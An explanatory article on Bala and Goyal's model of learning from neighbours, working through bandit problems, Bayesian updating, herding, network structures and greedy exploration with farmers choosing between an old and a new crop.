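# Bala and Goyal's model of learning from neighbours

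## Choosing between options whose payoffs are unknown

A farmer who has grown the same crop for years knows how often it does well. When a new crop becomes available, the farmer doesn't know whether it would do better or worse, but can find out by planting it or by seeing how it does on the farms of people who have. Doctors face much the same decision over a new treatment, and shoppers over an unfamiliar brand. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the economics of social learning by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), defines the term as people revising their beliefs by watching what others do, seeing the results, or talking with them.

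In *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal built a mathematical model of people in the farmer's position. Each decision-maker, or agent, chooses repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown, and sees what certain other agents choose and how those choices turn out. Bala and Goyal wanted to know how the pattern of who observes whom affects what the society learns.

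A farmer chooses between two crops each season. The farmer knows that the old crop succeeds in half of all seasons. The new crop succeeds with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and the farmer does not know which it is. An action is an option that an agent can choose in a given period. The old crop is the safe action, since the farmer knows its chance of success, and the new crop is the uncertain action. Bala and Goyal (1993) use the same example in *Learning from Neighbors*, the manuscript that became the article, with a general success rate in place of 0.6. They interpret it as a choice between an established technology and a new one.

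### Exploring and exploiting

Statisticians call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, traces it to William R. Thompson, who wrote in 1933 about the cruelty of running a medical trial without shifting patients between treatments as the evidence came in. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice, which had to turn left or right in a T-shaped maze, and then in people, who played a machine with two levers. Each lever paid out at random, at a rate the player did not know. A slot machine with a single lever was already called a "one-armed bandit" because it took people's money.

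Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a player who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has paid $10 twice and nothing three times, an average of $4. The right lever has paid $10 once and nothing four times, an average of $2. A player who now sticks to the left lever is exploiting, which means using the option that looks best on the evidence so far. A player who goes back to the right lever is exploring. That lever looks likely to pay less, but five pulls are a small sample and its low average may be due to bad luck. Each pull uses only one lever, so the player cannot exploit and explore at the same time.

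In the farmer's version, only the new crop's odds are unknown. The old crop still has good and bad seasons, but the farmer already knows how likely each is, so growing it for another season adds no information about either crop.

### How far one harvest should move a belief

Bayes' rule fixes how much a farmer should learn from a harvest, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds that the new crop is good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad. The farmer's prior belief, the one held before the harvest, gives the prior odds; the belief after the harvest, the posterior belief, gives the posterior odds. The rule is:

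posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the result if the crop is good ÷ probability of the result if it is bad)

Suppose the farmer thinks the new crop is good with probability 0.45, which is odds of 9 to 11. A harvest of the new crop succeeds with probability 0.6 if the crop is good and 0.4 if it is bad. A success would therefore multiply the odds by 3/2 and raise the probability to about 0.55, while a failure would multiply them by 2/3 and lower it to about 0.35. Because one success and one failure cancel out, the farmer's belief depends only on how many more successes than failures the farmer has seen, not on their order. A season of the old crop leaves the odds unchanged, because its result is equally likely whether the new crop is good or bad.

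With the same numbers, a farmer who believes there is a 0.45 chance that the new crop is good expects it to succeed with probability 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.49, against 0.5 for the old one. (In general, the new crop looks better exactly when the farmer thinks it more likely good than bad.) Planting it once therefore loses 0.01 of a harvest on average, so a farmer who considers only the coming season won't try it. If the trial fails, the farmer returns to the old crop and loses nothing more. If it succeeds, the farmer now expects the new crop to succeed 51% of the time and can keep planting it, gaining about 0.01 of a harvest in every later season. Averaged over both results, the trial gains about 0.005 of a harvest per later season. The farmer breaks even with two later seasons and gains five times the initial loss with ten, even before counting what further harvests would teach.

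### When others can see the result

Now suppose the farmer has a slightly more hopeful neighbour, who thinks the new crop is good with probability 0.55. On that belief the new crop has a 0.51 chance of success, so it looks like the better crop and the neighbour plants it. If the crop is equally good or bad on both farms, seeing the neighbour's harvest is as informative to the first farmer as a harvest at home. A success raises the first farmer's belief that the crop is good from 0.45 to 0.55, so next season the first farmer plants it too, without having had to try it first. The neighbour planted the crop only for its harvest, but anyone who could see the result could learn from it.

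The farmers can also stop producing that by-product. If the neighbour's first harvest fails, the neighbour's belief drops to about 0.45 and the first farmer's to about 0.35. Both then prefer the old crop, and growing it gives them no evidence that could change their minds. A good crop fails 40% of the time. If these two farmers have nobody else to watch and each looks only one season ahead, there is therefore a 40% chance that they give up a good crop for ever after a single harvest. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a similar problem in film recommendation, where a service that never suggests a film collects hardly any data about it because few people watch it. Bala and Goyal note that even an infinite society learns nothing if everyone's initial belief favours the safe action.

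A farmer who plans ahead might also put off a worthwhile trial, hoping to learn by watching a neighbour try it first. Bala and Goyal exclude this by making their agents myopic, meaning that each chooses the option with the highest expected payoff in the current period.

### Who observes whom

Goyal (2003), in *Learning in Networks*, describes a network as consisting of nodes, which stand for individuals, and arcs between them, which can stand for channels of information or for other ties. In Bala and Goyal's model, an arc means that one agent observes another. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose actions and results that agent sees, wherever they live. Agents also see their own results.

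Observation may go in only one direction. Readers of a farming journal learn how a research station's crop did, while its researchers may know nothing about the readers' fields. Bala and Goyal mention radio, television, books, journals and gossip as one-way channels.

A network is connected if a chain of observation leads from every agent to every other, with each agent in the chain observing the next. If a research station observes nobody, no chain leads from it to the farmers, so the network is not connected, however many farmers read the station's reports. Agents do not pass messages along these chains. When one farmer observes a second, who observes a third, the first never sees the third's harvest. That harvest can matter to the first farmer only by changing what the second plants.

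A few simple shapes recur in work on networks. With six farmers and observation running both ways, they look like this:

- In a complete network everyone observes everyone, so each farmer has five neighbours. Bala and Goyal call this public observability.
- In a circle each farmer observes the one on either side, and so has two neighbours.
- A line is a circle with one link cut. The four farmers in the middle have two neighbours each, and the two at the ends have one.
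- In a star one farmer, the hub, observes the other five, and each of those observes only the hub.

All four networks are connected, but they spread information unevenly. If all six farmers plant the new crop in the same season, each farmer in the complete network sees six results, including their own, while each farmer in the circle sees three. In the star, the hub sees six and everyone else sees two. In *Collaborative Learning of Stochastic Bandits over a Social Network*, Kolla, Jagannathan and Gopalan (2016) studied bandit players who could see their neighbours' rewards. They described the star as common in hierarchical social networks and showed that a group arranged this way can learn faster by using the hub to collect information. They also found that natural extensions of good single-player methods need not do well in a network, so moving from one farmer to many changes the problem.

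The complete network does not necessarily serve a society best, even though it gives everyone the most evidence to go on. The farmers' evidence depends on what they plant, which in turn depends on what they have seen, so the total stock of evidence is not fixed.

### Herds and rules of thumb

When Bala and Goyal began work on the model, economists had just become interested in how people who learn from one another can all make the same mistake. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives an example in which 100 people choose, one after another, between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that may be wrong, and all the signals are equally reliable. In the example, 99 of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses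 first.

That person goes to A. The second person infers that the first signal favoured A, and weighs it against a private signal for B. The two cancel, the odds return to 51 to 49, and the second person also goes to A. But the second person would have gone to A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from the second choice and is in the same position as the second. Everyone ends up in A, although the signals together make it practically certain that B is better. Each follower harms those further back in the queue by letting a private signal go to waste. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality.

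Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reached the same idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their agents decide in turn whether to adopt or reject something. Each has a signal of their own and sees only the decisions, not the signals, of those ahead of them. An informational cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on their own signal. Two matching choices at the start can start one, and even with very weak signals the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. If each signal is right with probability 0.6, their formula gives a 37% chance that a long queue settles on the wrong choice, only slightly better than the 40% chance of error for one person acting on a single signal.

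Agents in these models act once, and they see what their predecessors did but not what those predecessors knew or how the choice turned out. Learning can fail because the earlier signals are hidden. In a comparison case from the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person can see all the earlier signals, and beliefs come arbitrarily close to certainty about the right choice.

Bala and Goyal's agents choose repeatedly and see their neighbours' results, but those results depend on what people choose to try. Evidence about the new crop exists only if a farmer plants it, so a society can stop getting evidence about it even though nobody conceals anything. In a herding model, by contrast, each person receives a signal whatever they choose. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) points out that a planner who knew everyone's signals in such a model would only need to exploit that information.

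Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg had meanwhile modelled how much simpler agents learn from their neighbours' experience. In *Rules of Thumb for Social Learning* (1993), people choose between two technologies by fixed rules that ignore historical data and may favour the currently more popular technology. In some cases these naive rules still lead to fairly efficient decisions in the long run, though adjustment can be slow. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning* (1995), they found that the structure of communication determines whether everybody ends up making the same choice, and that less communication makes this more likely.

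Bala and Goyal's agents, by contrast, carry forward everything they have seen as a belief updated by Bayes' rule, and they give no weight to popularity as such. In *Learning from Neighbors*, a working paper from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, Bala and Goyal (1995) suggest that the more integrated a society is, the less room it has for diversity. This is roughly the reverse of what Ellison and Fudenberg found for communication. The models are too different for the two results to contradict each other, but the contrast suggests that a network's effect depends on how the people in it learn.

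The first version of the paper is dated October 1993. The working paper followed in 1995 and another revision in July 1996, when Bala was at McGill University in Montreal and Goyal was at Erasmus. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 1998, with "Neighbors" in the title changed to "Neighbours".

In all these versions, Bala and Goyal deliberately kept the individual agents simple. They explain that if agents were fully rational, the effect of the network would be hard to separate from each agent's reasons to experiment and from the difficult problem of inferring what the neighbours know. Leaving both out allowed them to study which features of a network help or hinder a society in adopting the better action, and when different groups within it can keep choosing different actions.

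## What the agents observe, believe and do

Bala and Goyal set out the model in full in the July 1996 revision of their paper. They start with a finite list of possible states of the world, each written θ. The state determines how good each action is. In the farmers' example, the new crop is good in one state and bad in the other. The true state is the same for every agent and never changes, but none of them knows which it is.

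An agent who takes an action x gets a random outcome y and a reward r(x, y). The probability of outcome y, given action x and state θ, is φ(y; x, θ). The new crop succeeds with probability 0.6 in the good state and 0.4 in the bad state, while the old crop succeeds with probability 0.5 in both.

An outcome can include more than the reward. A farmer might see how many plants died of blight as well as how much grain was left to sell, and the deaths could be useful evidence even though only the grain earns money. In the running example, the outcome is just the reward, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent's reward depends only on its own action and outcome, so neighbours matter only as a source of information. For example, the price of the new crop doesn't fall when many farmers grow it.

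An agent's belief μ gives a probability μ(θ) to each state. The payoff that the agent expects from action x is:

u(x, μ) = Σ μ(θ) × [Σ r(x, y) × φ(y; x, θ)]

The sum in square brackets runs over the possible outcomes and gives the average reward from x if θ is the true state. The other sum runs over the states and weights each average by how likely the agent thinks that state is. If outcomes vary continuously, as crop yields do, an integral replaces the sum over outcomes.

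In the two-state example, μ can stand for the probability that the new crop is good. The farmer then expects 0.6μ + 0.4(1 − μ), or 0.4 + 0.2μ, from the new crop and 0.5 from the old one. The two crops have the same expected payoff when μ is 0.5, and each agent may then choose either one.

### Neighbourhoods and prior beliefs

Bala and Goyal write N(i) for the set of agents whom agent i observes. The set includes i, so a farmer on a circle has two neighbours but an N(i) with three members. The society may be infinite, but each agent observes only a finite number of others. Any number of agents can observe the same person.

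Agents see actions and outcomes together, which matters for what they can learn. A farmer who heard that a neighbour had a good harvest, but not which crop the neighbour grew, could not tell whether the harvest was evidence about the new crop. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Wolitzky in which people see a sample of outcomes without the actions behind them. When the uncertain action in this model is cheaper than the safe one but always less likely to succeed, even very large samples do not ensure that people learn which to choose.

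Each agent starts with a prior belief that gives every state a probability above zero. Without this condition, some agents could never learn, because Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it. A farmer who started by giving the good state a probability of zero would still give it zero after a thousand successes.

Agents may have different priors, and the model does not explain why. With the running example's numbers, a farmer who starts at 0.55 is almost exactly one success ahead of one who starts at 0.45. If they see the same harvests, the first farmer stays one success ahead, so the two can plant different crops.

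### The order of events

Time runs in separate periods, which for the farmers are seasons. In each period:

1. Every agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff on their current belief. All agents choose at the same time.
2. Chance determines the outcome of each action, and each agent receives a reward.
3. Every agent i sees what the members of N(i) did and how it turned out.
4. Every agent updates their belief and carries it into the next period.

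*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which applies a version of the model to networks that change over time, groups these steps into experimenting and updating beliefs. "Experimenting" is slightly misleading, because agents in Bala and Goyal's model never choose an action in order to learn something.

### How beliefs change

Suppose that, in some period, agent j takes action cⱼ and gets outcome zⱼ. Agent i first works out how likely all the results in N(i) were in each state:

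Lᵢ(θ) = product, over every j in N(i), of φ(zⱼ; cⱼ, θ)

This product is the likelihood of the period's evidence. Agent i then multiplies the old belief by it:

new μᵢ(θ) = μᵢ(θ) × Lᵢ(θ) ÷ Σ μᵢ(θ′) × Lᵢ(θ′)

The denominator sums over every possible state θ′ so that the new probabilities add up to one. The probabilities of the individual outcomes can be multiplied together because Bala and Goyal assume that outcomes are independent given the true state. The agent's own result has the same weight as a neighbour's.

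Take a farmer with a prior of 0.55 who plants the new crop and has two neighbours who do the same. One of the three harvests succeeds and two fail. If the crop is good, the likelihood of these results is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. If it is bad, the likelihood is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The farmer's new belief is therefore:

(0.55 × 0.096) ÷ (0.55 × 0.096 + 0.45 × 0.144) ≈ 0.45

The farmer switches to the old crop. The same calculation is quicker with odds. The success cancels one failure, and the other failure multiplies the prior odds of 11 to 9 by 2/3, which gives 22 to 27. If one of the neighbours had grown the old crop instead, that harvest would have multiplied both likelihoods by 0.5, so it would not have affected the odds.

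Later researchers often let each agent try an action several times per period. In Weatherall's lecture slides, *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, agents make n attempts and share the number of successes, k. With the running example's numbers, a report of k successes in n attempts multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power 2k − n. Six successes on ten plots would multiply them by 2.25, as would two successes on two plots.

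### Three farmers on a line

Farmers A, B and C live along a road. B can see both of the others' fields, while A and C can each see only B's. All three initially believe that the new crop is good with probability 0.55. The table shows one possible run of harvests.

| | A (sees A, B) | B (sees A, B, C) | C (sees B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before period 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Period 1 | new crop, success | new crop, failure | new crop, failure |
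| Belief before period 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Period 2 | new crop, success | old crop | old crop |
| Belief before period 3 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Period 3 | new crop, success | new crop, success | old crop |
| Belief before period 4 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

After the first harvest the farmers disagree, although they started with the same belief and all follow the same rule. A has seen one success and one failure, which cancel out. B has seen one success and two failures, and C has seen two failures. Only A keeps planting the new crop.

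A's second success leads B to return to the new crop, but C cannot see A's field and learns nothing in period 2. In period 3, B's harvest succeeds, which gives C its first evidence in favour of the new crop. This isn't enough to change what C plants, but another success on B's farm would raise C's belief to 0.55. If A's second harvest had failed, all three farmers would have returned to the old crop permanently.

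By the end of period 3, the farmers have had four successes and two failures with the new crop. B, in the middle, has seen all six outcomes. A did not see C's early failure, so A is more confident than B. C has seen only one of the successes.

Bala and Goyal's agents learn from their neighbours' harvests but infer nothing from their neighbours' choices. When B returns to the new crop in period 3, C knows that neither B nor C grew it in period 2. If C also knew the network and everyone's priors, C could work out from B's choice that A must have had two successes, and would plant the new crop in period 4. Instead, C updates only on B's harvest, so C's belief rises to just 0.45 and C keeps to the old crop.

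### Myopia and bounded Bayesian updating

The agents depart from full rationality in two ways. They choose myopically, and they form their beliefs as what Bala and Goyal call bounded Bayesians. They apply Bayes' rule to the results they see, but learn nothing from a neighbour's choice of action.

*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) defines myopia using a discount rate δ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. An agent values a reward in the next period at δ times the same reward now, and a reward two periods away at δ² times. Agents are myopic if δ = 0 and strategic if δ is higher. The previous section's farmer with a belief of 0.45 had good reason to try the new crop if there were enough seasons ahead, but a farmer with δ = 0 gives future seasons no weight.

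Another common way to stop agents from experimenting is to assume that they never see their own payoffs and learn from separate signals instead, as *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* does. This would not have suited Bala and Goyal, who wanted the society's evidence to depend on what people do. Myopic agents' actions still affect that evidence, but the agents never choose an action in order to learn from it.

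Myopia and bounded Bayesian updating can each hold without the other. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, studied agents who each receive one private signal at the start and then repeatedly announce their best guess about the state. These agents are myopic, because they never make a worse guess now in order to learn more later, but they are not bounded Bayesians, because they draw every inference allowed by the guesses they see their neighbours make.

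Bala and Goyal wanted to study how information from neighbours affects what a whole society ends up doing. They begin their defence by arguing that this required agents whose choices were not arbitrary and who had a definite way of using what they learned from neighbours, but not agents who used all the information available to them.

If the agents were fully rational, the model would be a dynamic game of incomplete information, which is a game played over many periods by people who know different things. A farmer deciding what to plant would have to consider what the neighbours might try, what they had seen on farms out of view, and how they would respond to the farmer's own harvest, while the neighbours made the same calculations about the farmer. A new link in the network would change both what people see and how willing they are to experiment, so if a society adopted a good crop less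 often after gaining a link, it would be hard to say which change was responsible. The model avoids these complications by assuming that agents are myopic, so they have no incentive to experiment, and that they use bounded Bayesian updating, so they don't have to infer what their neighbours know.

Later work suggests that the inference problem is hard even when agents are myopic. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with a condition in which people repeatedly receive private signals and see what the others chose in earlier rounds. To its authors' knowledge, this case is analytically intractable, so they simulated Bayesian players instead, and had to assume that the players were myopic.

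Mossel and colleagues proved theorems about the long run for agents who draw such inferences. But in their model, all the private evidence arrives at the start, whatever anyone chooses. In Bala and Goyal's model, people's choices determine what evidence exists, so the theorems don't show that Bala and Goyal could have dropped bounded Bayesian updating.

Bala and Goyal's agents are myopic. Their choices determine what they see, but they don't take this into account when choosing. They therefore have no incentive for strategic experimentation, which means deciding how much to explore while knowing that others' exploration is informative too. Bikhchandani and colleagues, who call the setting quasi-Bayesian, mistakenly write that the agents have such incentives.

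Bala and Goyal concede that bounded Bayesian updating may be inefficient because it can waste information, but they add that it is consistent, which in statistics means that it leads to the truth given unlimited informative data. It also avoids what Bikhchandani and colleagues call correlation neglect, the mistake of treating information from several sources as independent when it partly comes from the same place. If farmers passed on opinions, news of one bad harvest could reach the same person through two friends and be counted twice. Bala and Goyal's agents use only results that they see for themselves, and count each one once.

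The rule also helps with the proofs. Because agents update their beliefs only on results, Bala and Goyal can bound how much bad news an agent might receive by looking at the possible results inside N(i), without working out what anyone's choices might reveal about people further away.

### More than two actions

The same two formulas also cover problems more complex than a choice between one safe and one uncertain action. In one of Bala and Goyal's examples, there are several uncertain actions, each with several possible quality levels, and a state of the world lists the quality of every action. One of their simulations has an old crop with a known success rate of 0.5 and three new crops, each with a possible success rate of 0.45, 0.55 or 0.60. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

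In this example, the crops' qualities are independent, so a farmer can keep a separate belief about each crop. Suppose a farmer thinks all three quality levels are equally likely for every new crop, which gives each an expected success rate of about 0.533. A success with one new crop would raise its expected rate to about 0.541, and a failure would lower it to 0.525. After a failure, the farmer would therefore switch to another new crop rather than to the old one. With several uncertain actions, a poor result from one can lead a myopic agent to try another.

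The states can also link actions. If two new crops both did well only in acidic soil, a state could specify the soil's acidity, and a harvest of either crop would be evidence about both. The agents' options can also include doing nothing, such as leaving a field empty or not buying any brand.

Outcomes also don't have to be successes and failures. Suppose the new crop yields 6 tonnes per hectare on average if it is good and 4 if it is bad, and yields follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A yield of 5 tonnes would leave the odds that the crop is good unchanged, a yield of 7 would multiply them by about 2.7, and a yield of 9 by about 7.4. One exceptional harvest can therefore outweigh several mediocre ones, which cannot happen when every success counts the same.

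Philosophers of science have used the model to study research communities. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) begins with scientists choosing between two options and later gives them three or more. Weatherall points out that the version with one safe action requires strong assumptions about what agents know. They must know the safe action's exact success rate and the only two rates that the uncertain action could have.

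In an alternative version of the model, agents know neither action's success rate and consider every value between 0 and 1 possible. An agent keeps two numbers for each action, a and b, and expects the action to succeed with probability a ÷ (a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. If a = b = 1, a success raises the expected rate from 0.5 to about 0.67. If a = b = 50, a success raises it only to about 0.505, because the agent already has much more evidence. There is no longer a safe action with a known success rate, so agents learn from whichever action they take. This version goes beyond Bala and Goyal's framework, which allows only a finite number of states.

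### Simplifications about evidence and links

Agents in the model see their neighbours' results accurately and don't suspect anyone of misremembering or lying about them. Under Bala and Goyal's rule, an agent gives a result the same weight whoever produced it. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) changes the rule so that agents treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. These agents all share honest evidence, but they can still split into lasting groups with opposing beliefs, and the community's beliefs are typically less accurate. The paper compares this to the dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics.

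The assumption that results are independent also excludes shared bad luck. If a single drought ruined the new crop on three neighbouring farms, Bala and Goyal's formula would count three separate failures and cut the odds that the crop is good to about 30% of what they were.

Because the true state never changes, evidence never goes out of date. A farmer in the fiftieth season gives a harvest from the first season as much weight as last year's. This would be a poor rule if pests were gradually adapting to the new crop. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) presents one of several later models in which the state changes. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that agents in such models can never learn the state exactly, and that they do better when some people's signals are much more precise than others', because this helps them separate recent information from old information.

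Finally, agents do not choose whom to observe. Each agent's set of neighbours, N(i), never changes, and observing them does not reduce the agent's payoff. A farmer cannot seek out someone who is growing the new crop or stop watching someone who never tries anything new. Goyal later treated learning on a given network and learning which links to form as separate topics. Bala and Goyal end their 1996 revision by asking which networks are likely to emerge, a question their model does not cover.

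## How exploration happens without being planned

Farmers in Bala and Goyal's model explore only because some of them think the uncertain action is better. If every farmer starts out believing there is a 0.45 probability that it is better, none of them tries it, so they learn nothing about it no matter how many of them there are.

The amount of evidence therefore depends on how optimistic the most hopeful agents are and how much bad luck they can have before they give up. Both are easiest to see for a farmer with no neighbours.

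### A farmer with no neighbours

Suppose the new crop is good, and a lone farmer starts out optimistic enough to plant it. The count of successes minus failures determines the farmer's belief. This count is a random walk that goes up by one each season with probability 0.6 or down by one with probability 0.4. The farmer gives up when failures outnumber successes by k, the smallest margin that brings the belief below one half. After that, the farmer grows only the old crop, so the count stops changing.

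Let q be the chance that the count, if the farmer kept planting, would ever fall to one below its present level. The next harvest fails with probability 0.4, which takes it there at once. Otherwise the count rises by one and must then fall by two levels, which has probability q × q. So:

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = 2/3. A good crop succeeds more often than it fails, so the count rises by 0.2 per season on average and must have a lowest point. This rules out q = 1, which would make the count certain to fall below every level, so q = 2/3. The farmer gives up only if the count falls by k levels, which has probability (2/3)ᵏ.

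| Prior belief | Net failures needed to give up (k) | Chance of abandoning a good crop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.09 |

A farmer is most likely to give up early. One who starts at 0.55 has a 0.40 probability of giving up after the first harvest and a 0.50 probability of having given up by the end of the third. A farmer who gets through the first few seasons has usually built up a lead of successes that later failures are unlikely to wipe out.

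The prior also limits the risk that a farmer abandons a good crop. A farmer gives up only when the evidence against the crop outweighs the prior odds in its favour, so this risk is always less than one divided by those odds. At a prior of 0.9, for example, it is less than one in nine, and it would be zero only if the farmer started out certain that the crop was good.

If a good crop succeeds with probability π and a bad one with probability 1 − π, then (1 − π)/π replaces 2/3. With π = 0.9, a farmer who starts with a belief of 0.55 abandons a good crop only 11% of the time. With π = 0.51, the farmer abandons it 79% of the time, but then loses only a hundredth of a harvest each season on average.

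A bad new crop fails more often than it succeeds, so a lone farmer who plants it is certain to abandon it eventually. The only permanent mistake the farmer can make is to give up a good new crop, because without planting it he gets no more evidence that could correct the mistake.

### Why any finite society can fail

Having neighbours can considerably reduce the risk of abandoning a good crop. Suppose a thousand farmers all observe one another, and all start with a belief of 0.45 that the new crop is good, except one optimist who starts at 0.55. Only the optimist plants it in the first season. If that harvest fails, nobody plants the crop again. If it succeeds, everyone else's belief rises to about 0.55, and the second season produces a thousand results. If the crop is good, those results will almost certainly favour it. The society abandons a good crop with a probability of about 0.40, against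 0.67 for the optimist alone.

No finite number of farmers brings the risk to zero. Bala and Goyal show this using the case in which the new crop is good and everyone starts out favouring it. Some finite run of failures, lasting T seasons, would make even the farmer with the highest prior switch to the old crop. Because the number of farmers is finite and the harvests are independent, there is a positive probability that every planting of the new crop, on every farm, fails for T seasons. If that happens, everyone switches to the old crop. They learn nothing from planting it, so nobody ever switches back.

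The argument shows that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. With six farmers, the most hopeful of whom starts at 0.9, it relies on 36 failures in a row, which have a probability of about five in a quadrillion. Much milder bad luck can be enough. Ten farmers who all observe one another and all start at 0.55 will abandon the crop after one season if four or fewer of their ten harvests succeed. If the crop is good, the chance that they abandon it after one season is 17%. For a hundred such farmers, the chance is 1.7%.

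The argument does not hold in an infinite society, because the probability that infinitely many independent harvests all fail is zero. Whether such a society finds the better crop depends on its members' priors and its network.

### Planning ahead does not remove the risk

A lone agent can settle on the worse action even without the farmer's myopia. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this for an agent who experiments optimally in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). His agent is a shop that can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely customers are to buy at either. The shop takes full account of what it would learn from each sale or lost sale, but there is still a positive probability that it ends up charging the less profitable price for ever. Two shops with identical customers can even settle on different prices.

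Suppose the farmer values each season's harvest at δ = 0.9 times the previous season's. On average, the new crop yields 0.1 of a harvest more per season than the old one if it is good, and 0.1 less if it is bad. A farmer close to giving up on the new crop can stop now, or continue until failures next outnumber successes by one.

To compare these choices, let a be the average present value of one harvest received on the day the farmer stops, if the crop is good, and let b be the same value if it is bad. They satisfy the equation for q with discounting added:

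a = 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6a²), so a ≈ 0.49

b = 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4b²), so b ≈ 0.73

Continuing is worthwhile if the odds that the crop is good are above (1 − b)/(1 − a), or about 0.52, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.34. The forward-looking farmer therefore keeps planting at beliefs between 0.34 and 0.5, where a myopic farmer would stop.

A farmer who starts at 0.55 now gives up after three net failures rather than one, and the chance of abandoning a good crop falls from 0.67 to 0.30. With δ = 0.99, the farmer gives up after six, and the chance is 0.09, the same as for a myopic farmer who starts at 0.9. Patience and optimism both make the farmer tolerate more failures. But as long as δ is below 1, the expected loss from another trial exceeds the expected benefit of learning from it once the farmer's belief is low enough, and an unlucky farmer with a good crop can reach that point.

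### When always exploiting works

Computer scientists call a rule that always exploits a greedy algorithm. They usually judge such rules by their regret, which is the expected reward lost by not using the best action every time. If μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ(aₜ) is that of the action chosen in period t, the regret after T periods is:

Regret(T) = μ* × T − E[μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T)]

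Here E stands for the expected value. A farmer who has abandoned a good crop loses 0.1 of a harvest every season. A myopic farmer who starts at 0.55 abandons the good crop with probability 2/3, so expected regret eventually grows by about 0.067 per season forever. The regret of good bandit algorithms grows only like the logarithm of T, so their average loss per period shrinks towards zero.

The farmer's one-sided mistake is an instance of a general result. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when greedy choice succeeds in problems with a finite list of possible reward patterns. The answer depends on what they call a decoy, a false account of the world in which an inferior action has its true average reward but is the best action available. An agent who believes the decoy uses the inferior action, gets the results the decoy predicts,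 and has no reason to change.

If the new crop is good, the state in which it is bad is a decoy, because in that state the old crop is best and succeeds half the time, just as it does in the true state. If the new crop is bad, there is no decoy, because a farmer who plants it finds that it succeeds 40% of the time, which is possible only if it is bad.

Slivkins and colleagues proved that a greedy algorithm's regret grows at most logarithmically when there is no decoy. When there is a decoy and the algorithm starts with one trial of each action, it has a positive chance of getting stuck on the inferior action for ever, though the guaranteed minimum for that chance can be tiny. Their algorithm fits past results by least squares instead of using Bayes' rule. They also found that almost any sensible algorithm does well on problems without a decoy, so greedy choice succeeds there mainly because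 the problems are easy.

If the two crops' success rates always added up to 1, growing the old crop would also show how well the new one does. For example, if the old crop succeeded 40% of the time, the new one would succeed 60% of the time. A farmer who wrongly preferred the old crop would therefore discover the mistake by growing it.

Variety in people's circumstances can also replace deliberate exploration. If the best crop depends on the soil in a known way, farmers on different soils will try different crops for their own benefit, and together they may produce all the evidence they need. Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy choice can succeed in such cases if circumstances are varied enough and rewards depend on them linearly.

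### A queue of customers

*Bandit Social Learning* estimates how often myopic behaviour fails when people have no such help. Its agents resemble customers reading reviews on a website. They arrive one at a time, see every earlier customer's choice and result, choose one of two products, and leave. They don't know either product's success rate, but they all see the same N₀ initial reviews of each.

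The customers need not be strictly greedy. Each may rate a product anywhere within √(η/n) of its average result, where n is the number of reviews and η measures how far customers may stray from the average. Optimists use the top of the range and pessimists the bottom. The range allows for many habits, including giving more weight to recent reviews.

For any fixed η, there is a positive chance that no customer ever chooses the better product. In the proof, this happens when, by chance, the better product gets poor initial reviews and the worse product's average never falls far below its true value. If the gap between their averages is wide enough, even a customer who is optimistic about the better product and pessimistic about the other will choose the worse one. The better product then gets no new reviews, so its poor average never recovers.

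When customers follow the averages and the products are close in quality, the chance of failure is at least of the order of 1/√N₀. A hundred times as many initial reviews might therefore reduce the risk only tenfold. Pessimists have the same problem. Optimism helps a great deal, because the minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially as η grows, and the paper shows that optimistic customers achieve this rate.

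Only a small fraction of customers need to be optimists. They keep trying the better product until there are enough reviews to persuade the rest. But for regret to grow only logarithmically with the number of customers, their optimism must grow with the logarithm of that number. With any fixed level of optimism, regret still grows in proportion to the number of customers.

The paper also has a result for Bayesian customers who share a correct prior. If one product's expected success rate is initially higher than the other's by d, then the probability that nobody ever tries the other is at least d. The proof uses the fact that new evidence does not change an expected value on average. Whenever a customer first tries the product that started behind, the first product's lead in expected success rate must be zero or less. The lead must still average d and can never be more than 1, so the cases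 in which nobody ever tries the other product must have a total probability of at least d.

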